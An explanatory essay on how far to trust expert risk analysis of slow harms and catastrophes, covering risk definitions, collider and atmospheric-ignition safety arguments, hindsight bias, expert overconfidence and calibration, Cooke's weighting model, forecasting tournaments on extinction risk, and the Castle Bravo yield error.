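# How far to trust expert risk analysis on slow harms and catastrophic risks, and how to raise the standard of evidence

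## What a risk analysis claims and what counts as success

A risk analysis is a reasoned estimate of what harm a technology could do, how likely that harm is and how large it would be. Governments, companies and laboratories ask for one before they build a reactor, switch on a particle collider or put a new chemical on the market. Experts have got some of these estimates right and others badly wrong. The people who receive an analysis can seldom redo the work, but they still have to decide how far to rely on it and what more to ask for before the activity goes ahead.

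*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) gives a widely used definition of risk. An analyst answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? The analyst records each scenario with its probability and damage as a triplet (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ), and the risk is the complete list, R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}. Sorting the triplets by damage and adding up the probabilities from the most damaging scenario to the least gives a curve that shows, for each level of damage, the chance of at least that much.

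Kaplan and Garrick object to the common formula "risk is probability times consequence". A technology that is certain to kill ten people every year and one with a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing ten million both give ten deaths a year under this formula, but no sensible government would manage them the same way. The second has a catastrophic tail, meaning improbable but very large losses at the far end of the range of possible outcomes. A meltdown at a nuclear power station is the familiar example. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, insists that analysts keep these extremes in the calculation however small their probabilities look, because people who left out a rare scenario have defended themselves after the disaster by saying it was too unlikely to consider.

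The list of scenarios is also never complete. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1970s American analysis of nuclear accidents, said they worried less about the scenarios in it than about the ones nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accept this criticism and add a final category, "other", which needs a probability like the rest. Few analysts give that probability, but a reader can always ask what they think it is.

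A slow, diffuse harm builds up over years and spreads thinly over many people, so its cause can't be identified from any single case. Air pollution from coal-fired power stations is an example. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on how societies manage new technology, gives estimates of 23,600 American deaths from the resulting respiratory illness in 2004 and 13,200 in 2010, after tighter controls. It compares them with the 1986 reactor fire at Chernobyl, which killed about 35 people soon afterwards. Projections add some 4,000 early cancer deaths among roughly five million people who received lower doses. Although Chernobyl was a sudden accident, nearly all of its projected toll is therefore also slow and diffuse. If a fifth of those five million people were going to die of cancer anyway, the accident adds 4,000 deaths to a million, and no doctor could tell which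 deaths it caused.

### Four kinds of analysis

A bounding argument aims to show that a risk cannot exceed some limit even if every uncertain quantity takes its most dangerous value. It relies on physical theory and observations of nature, and at best it rules the danger out. Physicists on the wartime atomic bomb project argued this way about whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. A more recent case is the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the accelerator at the CERN laboratory near Geneva. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) explain in *Probing the Improbable* that cosmic rays (fast particles from space) already cause collisions like the LHC's in the atmosphere, on the Moon and elsewhere.

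In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, written for CERN, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) compared the collider's collisions with those caused by cosmic rays. Each of the two main detectors would see about 10¹⁷ proton collisions over the planned life of the experiments. More than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays of at least equal energy have struck the Earth since it formed, equivalent to about a hundred thousand LHC programmes, without destroying it. New particles from a collider would tend to move slowly and could stay in the Earth, whereas those from cosmic rays might fly straight through, so the Earth's survival is not enough to rule out every danger. The reviewers therefore allowed, against accepted theory, that a microscopic black hole might be both stable and electrically neutral, and pointed to the survival of white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop one.

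Probabilistic risk assessment is an engineering method that combines the failure rates of parts and human actions into the probability of an accident. Engineers list failure scenarios, then quantify them using operating records, test results, and data on similar parts elsewhere. The designers of the first nuclear power plants, for example, drew on the US Navy's experience with submarine reactors. The result is a distribution of losses. Much of the difficulty lies in applying one rule, which Paté-Cornell gives as p(A and B) = p(A) × p(B given A). Suppose a plant has two cooling pumps, each of which fails on one demand in a thousand. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in a million demands. If floods tend to knock out both, so that the second fails one time in ten when the first has failed, both fail together once in ten thousand demands, which is a hundred times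 as often, even though each pump's own failure rate is the same.

In a population study of exposure and disease, researchers record who came into contact with a substance, how heavily and for how long, and who later fell ill. They compare rates of illness in more and less exposed groups, allowing for differences such as age and smoking. This gives an estimate of the extra illness for a given exposure, with a margin of error, which they can multiply across everyone exposed to get the total burden. The estimate can come late, because latency (the time between exposure and visible harm) may last decades. A study of a few thousand people can also miss an effect that could kill a great many across a whole country, because the effect is too small to stand out from ordinary illness.

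Analysts use elicited expert opinion when theory, operating data and health records are insufficient. Specialists give their judgement as a probability, a range, or sometimes just an adjective. In Kaplan and Garrick's interpretation, an expert who puts the probability of an event at 0.632 is as confident of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or less from a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. Paté-Cornell calls expert opinions "both essential and controversial". Some experts are unaware of the gaps in their knowledge, and some bias their answers towards the decision they would like. She would confine each expert to the parts of the problem where they have real experience. When experts disagree, she would weight them by credibility or, often better, bring them together to compare their sources and reasoning. Other kinds of analysis also contain elicited opinion, such as an engineer's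 guess at how often an operator will misread a gauge, which remains a guess however much arithmetic is done with it.

### Three senses of success

People who call an analysis successful may mean that its conclusion was true, that its reasoning was sound, or that somebody acted on it. Analyses meet only some of these standards more often than one might expect.

The conclusion of the collider reviews has held up better than the reasons for it. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (1999), written before Brookhaven National Laboratory opened its heavy-ion collider, Busza and colleagues found that well-established physical laws "firmly excluded" the proposed catastrophes. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), Kent pointed to possible flaws in the bounds that came from observation, but did not challenge the theoretical arguments.

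Johnson (2021), in *Uncertain Risk, Science Experiments, and the Courts*, follows the black-hole question through the next decade. In 1999 physicists dismissed it on the ground that no accelerator could reach the necessary energy. Two teams of theorists showed in 2001 that, on certain assumptions, the LHC could. A CERN group replied in 2003 that any such black hole would evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, an effect that nobody has observed. After William Unruh, one of the pioneers of that theory, questioned it, physicists based a new safety argument on the survival of dense stars. Johnson overstates the change when he writes that CERN stopped relying on Hawking radiation, because Ellis and colleagues still put it forward in 2008, with the stars as a second defence. But his main complaint stands. Physicists concluded throughout that the risk was negligible, and experience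 has not contradicted them, but anyone who accepted that conclusion in 2000 was relying on a premise about accelerator energies that no longer held a year later.

Conversely, a sound warning can go unused. Several near misses came before the 2010 blowout of BP's well in the Gulf of Mexico, and Paté-Cornell describes a crew that hoped the disaster would not happen on their watch.

Risk estimates are also hard to judge by whether they turn out to be true. If an engineer puts the chance of a dam failing next year at one in a hundred, neither the dam's failure nor its survival would prove the estimate right or wrong. Only a long run of such estimates can show whether the numbers were any good, and we don't have one for the largest disasters.

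Kaplan and Garrick distinguish a hazard from the risk it poses. The ocean is a hazard to everyone who crosses it, but the risk is great in a rowboat and small in a liner. Analysts and regulators can miss a hazard by treating a real danger as absent or minor (a false negative), or raise a false alarm by acting on a danger that later proves absent or minor (a false positive). Missed hazards injure people, while false alarms burden those who would have made or used the technology. An expert panel can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, so a low count of false alarms is, by itself, little evidence of good analysis.

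### Why the record is hard to read

Counting past cases is an unreliable way to find out how far experts deserve trust, because false alarms are rarely written up. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) collects histories of mercury, vinyl chloride, tobacco smoke, leaded petrol and many other hazards, and says that most of them are missed hazards. The editors chose the topics with an advisory board, members of the agency's scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy devoted to occupational and environmental health. They commissioned authors who had already worked extensively on each case. This process is good for producing informed histories but not a representative sample. The histories establish that many proven harms had early warnings. To judge how much weight a warning deserves, one would also need the warnings that came to nothing,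 but the volume has only one chapter on false alarms, against nine on missed hazards in the same part.

Knowing the outcome also changes how people judge the evidence. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked some people whether a city should pay for a precaution against a river flood, as if at an administrative hearing, and others whether it should have done so, as if at a trial after the flood. Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023) reports that 24% of the first group wanted the precaution, while 56.9% of the second thought the city should have taken it. The second figure includes people whose instructions were meant to counter the effect of hindsight. Those who knew about the flood also rated it as having been more likely. Anyone reading the history of a famous disaster also knows the outcome, so a warning that was ignored will look clearer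 than it did at the time.

The size of the distortion is still unsettled. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's original 1975 experiment. One, with 890 participants, succeeded, and the other two failed. A second entry, FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, records a successful repeat of a related 1977 study, with a moderate average effect of 0.40 standard deviations. The thirty-point gap in the flood experiment therefore can't be used as a correction factor in other cases. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* describes a separate distortion called outcome bias, in which people assume that whoever caused an accident was careless, regardless of how foreseeable they think it was.

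Outcomes still deserve some weight. *Hindsight Evidence*, another law review article, criticizes courts for having no consistent view on whether a result is evidence about the decision behind it. It is evidence, but a disaster is much stronger evidence against a risk analysis than the absence of one is in its favor. Suppose a reader gives 90% credence to an analysis that puts the yearly chance of disaster at one in a million, and 10% to the possibility that the analysts missed something and the true chance is one in a thousand. A disaster in the first year should raise that 10% to about 99%, while twenty years without one should lower it only to 9.8%.

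Decades without a disaster are therefore weak evidence that a risk was managed well. *Social Control of Technological Risks* makes the same point about nuclear power, where a low death toll does not prove good management. It is even harder to tell whether precautions averted a disaster. In the early 1970s, biologists feared that organisms with recombined DNA might spread out of control. They paused research for a time, laboratories tightened their safety rules, the work resumed, and nothing terrible followed. The precautions may have worked, there may never have been much danger, or the researchers may have been lucky. The outcome looks the same in each case. Safety in civil aviation is easier to judge because small failures happen regularly and investigators track them closely.

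Extinction is the extreme case, since no one survives to record it. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, argue that the Earth's survival for billions of years cannot by itself show that planet-sterilising events are rare, because observers can only exist on planets that have survived. They therefore use the date of the Earth's formation to estimate the risk. If such events were common, nearly all observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed rather late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. From this they derive an upper limit of roughly one sterilising event per billion years, at 99.9% confidence. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, raise the same concern about asteroids and supervolcanoes, whose observed frequencies, they say, systematically understate the true danger.

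Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, disagrees. He imagines a planet where each generation faces some chance of an eruption and each eruption has some chance of ending life. The earlier papers are right that, given that life has lasted a long time, the true rate of eruptions is probably higher than the recorded rate. But life's long survival is also evidence that the rate is low, and in his model the two effects cancel. The recorded frequency is then about as good a guide to the true rate as the frequency of heads in a long run of tosses is to a coin's bias.

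Thomas seems to have the stronger argument about natural hazards, which have a geological record to debate. A new technology has no such record, and Tegmark and Bostrom acknowledge that their limit does not in general cover human-made disasters. Readers have to judge an analysis of a new technology before the outcome is known, using its reasoning, its inputs and the people who produced it to decide how far to rely on it and what more to ask for.

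## Deciding when expert judgement deserves weight

Experts learn to judge well only if their work gives them the chance. In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to settle when it does, and they mostly agreed. They had expected to disagree, because Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgement, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under pressure without comparing options.

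Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, conclude that skilled judgement requires an environment regular enough for present signs to reliably predict later events, and long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care have both. Infants who are developing a serious infection show early signs, and after a nurse spots them, blood tests soon confirm or refute her judgement. Some of the signs these nurses relied on had not yet appeared in the medical literature. Stock traders lack a regular environment, because a share's price already reflects any public clue to its future.

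Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to predict which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands between patients, so he was infecting them himself. His confidence was no guide to his skill, and this is true more generally, because people tend to feel sure when their information is consistent, even if it is flimsy.

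Most professionals are skilled at some parts of their job and poor at others, which Kahneman and Klein call "fractionated expertise". An auditor may be good at checking unpaid invoices but bad at spotting fraud. Readers should therefore ask whether experts, however senior, have practice making the particular kind of estimate they are giving. Practice matters less when the experts show a full calculation, because other specialists can check each step.

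### Where feedback is missing

Weather forecasters meet both conditions, since they make many similar predictions and soon learn the results. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, call them the classic example of good calibration, meaning that their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it rains on about thirty of them. Even so, forecasters do better on temperature and rain than on hail.

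Reactor accidents are a mixed case. The physics is regular, and engineers get frequent feedback on pumps, valves and minor faults, but almost none on the sequences of failures that melt a core. An engineer can judge expertly how often a pump fails to start and still have no tested skill at judging how often a fire, a jammed valve and a confused operator will coincide.

With low-dose toxins, the environment may be perfectly regular, in that a given exposure raises the rate of a disease by a fixed amount, but experts get too little feedback to learn from it. A doctor who told a patient thirty years ago that a solvent was harmless will probably never find out whether that was true. Hammitt and Shlyakhter mention one of the few studies of calibration in risk analysis, which tested industrial hygienists' estimates of chemical workers' exposure. The hygienists were reasonably accurate about the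 average and about the most exposed tenth of workers, although they substantially overestimated the median. Researchers can check such estimates soon afterwards by measuring exposure, but they would have to wait decades to check predictions about the cancers it may cause.

Experts get no feedback on a technology that nobody has used, and they may not know whether its environment is regular. If well-tested theory covers the technology, they can reason from the theory. Otherwise they have to argue from older technologies, and their choice of comparison is itself an untested judgement.

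Experts get little feedback on their judgements about slow harms, where cases are hidden among ordinary illness, or about unprecedented catastrophes, which haven't happened yet. An expert who has been wrong for thirty years has had the same experience as one who has been right, so a long career can add confidence without adding skill. A population study can eventually provide feedback on a slow harm, but for a catastrophe the closest substitutes are near misses and failures of individual parts.

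### Knowing a subject and estimating its risks

In *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, Rae and Alexander (2017) reviewed research from several fields to find out whether experts estimate the risk of major accidents more accurately than other people. They looked for an advantage in experts' private information, general forecasting skill and understanding of causes.

Experts' private information helps little because there are too few past accidents to learn from. Insurance underwriters estimated death rates only slightly better than lay people did, even though they dealt with those rates at work. Experts lose this advantage when nobody knows the answer until after the estimate, yet they still give narrower ranges than lay people do. Some people forecast unusually well across many questions, but they showed this in contests about news and politics, so they may simply know a lot about current affairs.

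Rae and Alexander take understanding of causes more seriously. An engineer can calculate whether a loaded structure will stand, and a climate scientist can estimate how much a given rate of carbon dioxide emissions will warm the planet. Experts have the greatest advantage when a few physical laws from a single field determine the answer. Their advantage shrinks when nobody is sure what belongs in the model, as when a climate scientist tries to predict how governments will respond to the warming. Estimating a technology's risk usually involves both kinds of question, so someone can know the subject thoroughly and still be guessing about much of the risk.

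Rae and Alexander's review rests on weaker evidence than its conclusions suggest. They cite an earlier survey of eight studies comparing expert and lay judgements of risk, none of which measured whether the estimates were accurate. There is thus little evidence that experts estimate accident risks better than other people, but this doesn't show that they are no better. The experts in those studies did disagree with one another, so some of their estimates must have been wrong.

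Rae and Alexander point out that standards for safety-critical systems set target failure rates too low for anyone to demonstrate. Nobody can check an expert's claim that a system meets such a target. The expert is in effect endorsing the system's design and the care that went into it, and a reader can ask for evidence about those directly.

Rae and Alexander find that combining several experts' estimates nearly always improves on picking one expert, and that a simple average does as well as more elaborate methods. Suppose the true number of accidents is 18 and two experts guess 10 and 30. Their errors are 8 and 12, but their average, 20, is off by only 2. If they guess 10 and 14 instead, both are too low, and their average, 12, is off by 6, which is no better on average than picking one of them at random. Averaging cancels errors in opposite directions but does not remove a bias that the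 whole panel shares, perhaps because its members trained in the same school or depend on the same funder.

Rae and Alexander would have experts describe risks and stop presenting their estimates as measurements. That seems right as a warning about precision, but a government deciding whether to license a plant still has to compare risks, and words are no safer than numbers for doing so. Rae and Alexander note that experts differ widely over what "medium likelihood" means. A wide numerical range at least shows the reader how much the expert claims to know. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* adds that nobody can tell well-calibrated experts from overconfident ones until the experts state their confidence explicitly and somebody compares it with experience.

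### How overconfident experts are

Hammitt and Shlyakhter report that when psychologists ask people for a range that should contain the true value half the time, the true value typically falls outside it 55 to 75% of the time. Ranges that should miss only 2% of the time miss 20 to 45% of the time.

Many of these experiments used general-knowledge questions, but specialists can also underestimate uncertainty in their own subject. Henrion and Fischhoff's *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986) found this among physicists, who have better instruments and stricter habits of reporting error than almost anyone. The paper compared published values of constants such as the speed of light with later, more precise ones, and counted a surprise whenever the new value was more than 2.3 reported standard deviations from the old. If the stated errors had been right, about 2% of new values would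 have been surprises, but the actual share varied between about 10% and 40%. Robert Millikan's value for the charge of the electron, for example, was off by 0.6%, or three standard deviations.

Expert reviewers who weighed all the measurements were also too confident in the values they recommended. CCSP's *Cognitive Challenges in Estimating Uncertainty* (2008), a draft from the US Climate Change Science Program, notes that for about 25 years the recommended range for the speed of light excluded today's value. The range was only one standard deviation either way, so it should miss about a third of the time. Successive reviewers also relied on much of the same data, so the 25 years don't count as 25 separate mistakes, but they do show that specialists can agree on a wrong number for a long time.

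*Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) repeated the exercise on a much larger scale, with 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in medicine, physics and other fields. Bailey took pairs of measurements of the same quantity and divided their difference by their combined uncertainty. For physical constants, 22% of the differences exceeded two standard uncertainties, where a bell curve predicts 4.6%. About 8% exceeded five, where a bell curve predicts fewer than one in a million. Stated uncertainties were therefore least reliable for extreme errors, and estimates of catastrophic risk concern extremes. When laboratories measured the same sample without knowing the expected answer, 12% of the differences still exceeded five standard uncertainties, which a desire to match an accepted value can't explain.

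Hammitt and Shlyakhter propose a correction that treats the reported standard deviation as too small by an unknown factor. Under a bell curve, the true value lies more than two reported standard deviations from the estimate about 5% of the time. When they fit the correction to past errors, that share rises to about 25% for physical and environmental measurements and almost 50% for forecasts of population and energy use. An energy forecaster's "95% range" may therefore have only slightly more than a 50% chance of containing the true value.

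These are averages across many forecasts, and no single correction suits everyone. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025) quotes a classic experiment by Alpert and Raiffa, in which twice as many true values fell outside people's 50% ranges as inside. But they thought telling people to widen their ranges wasn't enough, because the errors varied so much between people and between questions.

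Overconfidence can also make further research look less useful than it is. Suppose a project has a benefit of 1 and an unknown side effect, whose harm is equally likely to be anything from −3 to 3 on the same scale (negative harm is a benefit). A third of the time the harm exceeds the project's benefit, by 1 on average, so learning the side effect before deciding whether to go ahead is worth about 0.33. A panel that feels sure the harm lies between −1 and 1 will value the same research at zero. Hammitt and Shlyakhter set out this case in general form. They also construct one where overconfidence makes research look more useful than it is, but they expect overconfidence to lead analysts to undervalue research in many real risk problems. A confident panel's advice that no more study is needed therefore deserves particular suspicion.

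### Weighting experts by a test

Roger Cooke's classical model, a widely used form of structured elicitation, tests the experts as part of the study. It has five steps:

1. The analyst writes seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows and the experts don't, alongside the target questions that the study is about.
2. For each question, every expert gives a value they are 5% sure the truth lies below, another for 50% and another for 95%. These three values divide the possible answers into four bands, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values.
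3. The analyst computes a calibration score from the share of seed answers that fell in each band, and an information score that is higher for narrower ranges.
4. The analyst multiplies the two scores, gives zero weight to anyone whose calibration is below a cutoff (often 0.05), and scales the remaining products to add up to one.
5. The analyst uses these weights to average the experts' probabilities on the target questions.

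TU Delft's course page *Computing calibration scores* gives the calibration score as Cal = 1 − F(2m × I(s, p)). Here m is the number of seed questions, s is the list of observed shares of the expert's answers in each of the four bands, p is the ideal list (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05), and I(s, p) is the sum of sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ) over the bands. F is the cumulative chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. An expert whose ten answers fall 1, 2, 5 and 2 in the four bands scores 0.19.

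TU Delft also supplies fictional answers from three experts to five seed questions about Dutch eating habits. Asked what percentage of adults eat fruit daily, where the truth is 50, expert 1 gives 44, 46 and 49, expert 2 gives 30, 40 and 55, and expert 3 gives 38, 47 and 55. The information score compares each expert's answers with an even spread over a range that covers everyone's answers and the true value, plus a tenth at each end. Applying the model to all five questions gives these results:

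| Expert | True values in the four bands | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 0, 1, 2 | 0.002 | 1.19 | 0.002 | 0% |
| 2 | 0, 2, 2, 1 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.108 | 42% |
| 3 | 1, 2, 1, 1 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.152 | 58% |

Expert 1 gives the narrowest ranges, but they miss the true value four times out of five, so expert 1 gets no weight. Expert 3 is less well calibrated than expert 2 but gets more weight for giving narrower ranges. If experts 1, 2 and 3 put the chance that a food contaminant exceeds its legal limit at 2%, 20% and 10%, the weighted average is about 14%, compared with 11% if all three are weighted equally.

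Five questions are too few for a real study because a small change in one true answer can shift the weights substantially. If the true answer to the calorie question had been 105 instead of 108, expert 3's weight would have risen from 58% to 72%, with the experts' answers unchanged. Anyone relying on such a study should ask how many seed questions it used and how much the result changes when one is left out.

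Colson and Cooke (2017) tested the model on 33 professional studies, using some of the seed questions to set the experts' weights and the rest to score the result. When four-fifths of the questions were used to set weights, performance weighting beat equal weighting on calibration and information combined in 26 of the 33 studies. The gain came from narrower ranges, which made the weighted answers about twice as informative, but their calibration was only about three-quarters as good as with equal weights. That trade-off may suit a routine engineering estimate, but it is less suitable when the decision depends on an extreme outcome that a narrower range could exclude.

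The test also used held-out seed questions, so it can't settle the main objection. In a dispute with Cooke described by Rae and Alexander, Bolger and Rowe argue that seed questions mostly reward skill at expressing probabilities, so someone with that skill and little knowledge of the subject could outscore a real specialist. Cooke replies that the weights are supposed to reflect calibration, and that there is no reason to think good calibration won't carry over to the target question. How far it carries over surely depends on the questions. A question about last year's pump failures is a fair test for someone forecasting next year's, but it's much harder to think of a question with a known answer that resembles estimating the chance of a new technology causing a global disaster.

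### Forecasting tournaments and long-run risk

Forecasting tournaments score people on events that haven't happened yet, so participants can't do well just by recalling facts. The Forecasting Research Institute applied this method to human extinction in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It recruited 169 people, of whom 89 were superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in earlier contests) and most of the others were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and biological threats. They forecast alone, then argued in teams and revised their answers. The organisers could score near-term forecasts against events. For distant questions, they rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts, which measures how well people understand each other's views but doesn't show who is right.

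The median domain expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The gap was widest on extinction caused by AI, where the medians were 3% and 0.38%. Months of discussion, with prizes for persuasive arguments, hardly narrowed it.

When the Institute scored the near-term questions in 2025, it found no significant difference in overall accuracy between the two groups. Both had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. The superforecasters had put the chance of an AI system performing at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and the experts had put it at 8.6%. AI systems did so in July 2025. In 2026, the Institute reported that experts were still underestimating AI progress.

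These misses are a good reason to distrust forecasts that AI capabilities will advance slowly. They are weaker evidence about the risk of extinction, which also depends on what happens once the capabilities exist. A forecaster might give a 20% chance to very powerful AI by 2100 and a 2% chance that it would then cause extinction, for a total of 0.4%. If these errors led the forecaster to raise the 20% to 80%, the total would be 1.6%, still about half the experts' figure. Olympiad results don't test the 2%, and a forecaster who was right about the pace of progress may be badly wrong about that estimate, in either direction.

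Waiting won't settle the disagreement between superforecasters and experts about AI risk, because survival to 2100 is likely on both groups' estimates (99.6% for superforecasters and 97% for experts) and so would barely favour one over the other. Until there is evidence on the conditional question, the gap between the groups is best treated as the minimum uncertainty, since both could be wrong in the same direction.

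## Ruling out a catastrophe from physical theory

A bounding argument depends less on its author's record than a forecast does, because other physicists can check the steps. The best-known early example comes from the wartime atomic bomb project. In 1942 Edward Teller asked a small group of physicists at Berkeley what would happen to the air if an atomic bomb exploded in it. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If that energy set off more fusion nearby, the whole atmosphere might burn.

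Hans Bethe, who later headed the theoretical division at the Los Alamos laboratory, recalled the episode in a 1991 interview with Horgan (*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*). Bethe worked on the problem and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". Teller later gave the problem to Emil Konopinski, whose calculations Bethe thought much better than his own.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

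Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in LA-602, a secret Los Alamos report of August 1946. They compared the rate at which reactions between nitrogen nuclei add energy to hot air with the rate at which the air loses energy. The loss occurs mainly because electrons give off radiation as they swerve past nuclei, and air is so transparent that most of this radiation escapes. LA-602 calls the ratio of loss to gain the safety factor. If it is above 1, the air loses energy faster than it gains it, and the reaction dies out.

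Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei react, so the authors chose to exaggerate the danger wherever they were unsure. They assumed that every collision between two nitrogen nuclei causes a reaction, which gave a cross section (the effective target area one nucleus presents to another) of about 2 barns, where a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres. Experimenters who fired neutrons and alpha particles at nitrogen had found cross sections that peaked at only about an eighth of a barn. In one version of the calculation, the authors also ignored the electrical repulsion that keeps slow nuclei apart. They assumed that each reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV) and that all of this energy stayed where the reaction took place.

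Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. But the margin narrowed as the air got hotter, and the safety factor fell to about 1.6 just above 10 MeV (more than a hundred billion degrees). The paper describes this as the only disquieting feature of the result.

A factor of 1.6 would be alarming if the inputs were realistic, but the factor is about 25 if nitrogen nuclei react with each other no more readily than with neutrons or alpha particles. No bomb could heat enough air to 10 MeV either. The hot region has to be wide enough for the reaction products to give up their energy before they escape, and the paper considers a sphere about 57 metres in radius. Heating that much air would take all the energy from the complete fission of roughly 1,500 tonnes of bomb material. That is more than 20,000 megatons of TNT, or over a million Hiroshima bombs, and in practice most of a bomb's energy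 would not go into heating this air. In a fire that large, radiation would also collide with hot electrons as it escaped and carry off still more energy.

The authors nevertheless ended by allowing that some "less simple mode of burning" might sustain itself, and that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might contaminate the whole world. They called further work "highly desirable" because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, at the Livermore laboratory, found that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction. A reaction in the oceans would require about twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as they contain, and a bomb of 20 million megatons to start it.

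LA-602 came a year after the first bomb test, so it can't show how strong the case for safety was before the test. Physicists had done earlier versions of the calculation, but in October 1945, in a letter defending the safety of the hydrogen bomb, Teller told Enrico Fermi that their conclusions before the test had relied on longer extrapolations from known facts.

Bethe (1946) gave the public a different argument, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Most of a bomb's weight is inert material that has to heat up too, so the surrounding air or water reaches only about a million degrees. The centres of ordinary stars reach about 20 million degrees, and even there the reaction between hydrogen and carbon takes millions of years, which is at least 10¹⁴ times too slow for an explosion. Bethe extrapolated from the energies of laboratory experiments, where physicists had tested the theory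 well, to lower ones. He also allowed for the strongest possible resonance (an energy at which nuclei react unusually readily). He treated the stars only as supporting evidence, because estimates of their internal temperatures also depend on theory.

Bethe's margin is far wider because he asked an easier question. He considered the temperatures that existing bombs could produce, whereas Konopinski, Marvin and Teller considered every temperature. Bethe's answer therefore depended on the bomb's design, and he said physicists would have to re-examine the question before testing any improved bomb.

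### Three in a million

Many accounts of this episode give the risk as a number. The number comes from an interview with Arthur Compton, who had directed the bomb project's Chicago laboratory, published by the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) reports that Compton had decided not to go ahead if the chance of catastrophe was greater than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, a ninth as large.

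In Kent's version, three in a million was the most risk Compton would accept, and "slightly less" was an estimate of the actual risk. Neither is a bound derived from the physics. Kent notes that LA-602 contains no probability and no result from which to derive one. LA-602 shows that energy losses exceed gains even under assumptions that exaggerate the danger. Turning this into a probability would require an estimate of the chance that those assumptions still understated the danger, which LA-602 does not provide.

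Bethe rejected the figure of three in a million, but his two explanations don't fit together well. He wrote in the *Bulletin* that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was "no chance whatever" of igniting the atmosphere. In 2000, when Kent asked him about the figure through an intermediary, he suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". Compton never corrected the interview, so Kent infers that he probably did give the figure. Bethe also told Horgan that Compton never saw the calculations. Nobody should therefore cite three in a million as the laboratory's estimate of the risk, although it may be evidence of how large a risk one senior official would have accepted.

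### Castle Bravo

Los Alamos made a serious error in another calculation eight years after LA-602. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, its scientists predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons for Castle Bravo, a thermonuclear test at Bikini in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. The explosion produced 15 megatons, and fallout spread over 7,000 square miles. *The Physicist and The Sheep Farmer* (Waldman, 2026) reports that all 23 crew members of the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese fishing boat outside the declared danger zone, developed radiation sickness, and one died that September. Both the wind and the higher yield contributed to the disaster. The United States later made the danger zone eight times larger.

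Waldman repeats the usual explanation that the bomb's designers overlooked part of the reaction. In the popular version, they did not foresee what lithium-7, the more common form of lithium in the fuel, would do. Fast neutrons can split lithium-7 to produce tritium, which fuses readily and adds to the explosion.

Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, conclude that this explanation is false. Modern calculations at Los Alamos, and an independent check at Livermore, found that lithium-7 added little to Bravo's yield. Physicists did have a gap in their knowledge of lithium-7. By 1954 they knew enough to expect it to produce tritium, but the first observation of the process appeared in a paper dated the day of the test, which estimated a cross section of 50 millibarns for one route. By July, Los Alamos had raised its figure for tritium production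 to 325 millibarns. Bates and Chadwick suspect other faults in the yield prediction, perhaps in the equations for how the materials behaved under extreme conditions, and think the true cause may never be known.

Castle Bravo is still a good example of how a best estimate can fail. A best estimate uses the most likely value of each quantity, so it comes out too low if the designers omit a reaction that releases energy. An upper bound uses the highest value the evidence allows, which can cover reactions nobody has studied. For lithium-7, the July report also gave 410 millibarns for all inelastic collisions (those in which the neutron excites or breaks up the nucleus). Tritium production is only one result of these collisions, so an analyst could have used 410 as its upper bound without knowing how much of the total produced tritium. The modern value for tritium production is 302, which is below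 that bound and about six times the published 50.

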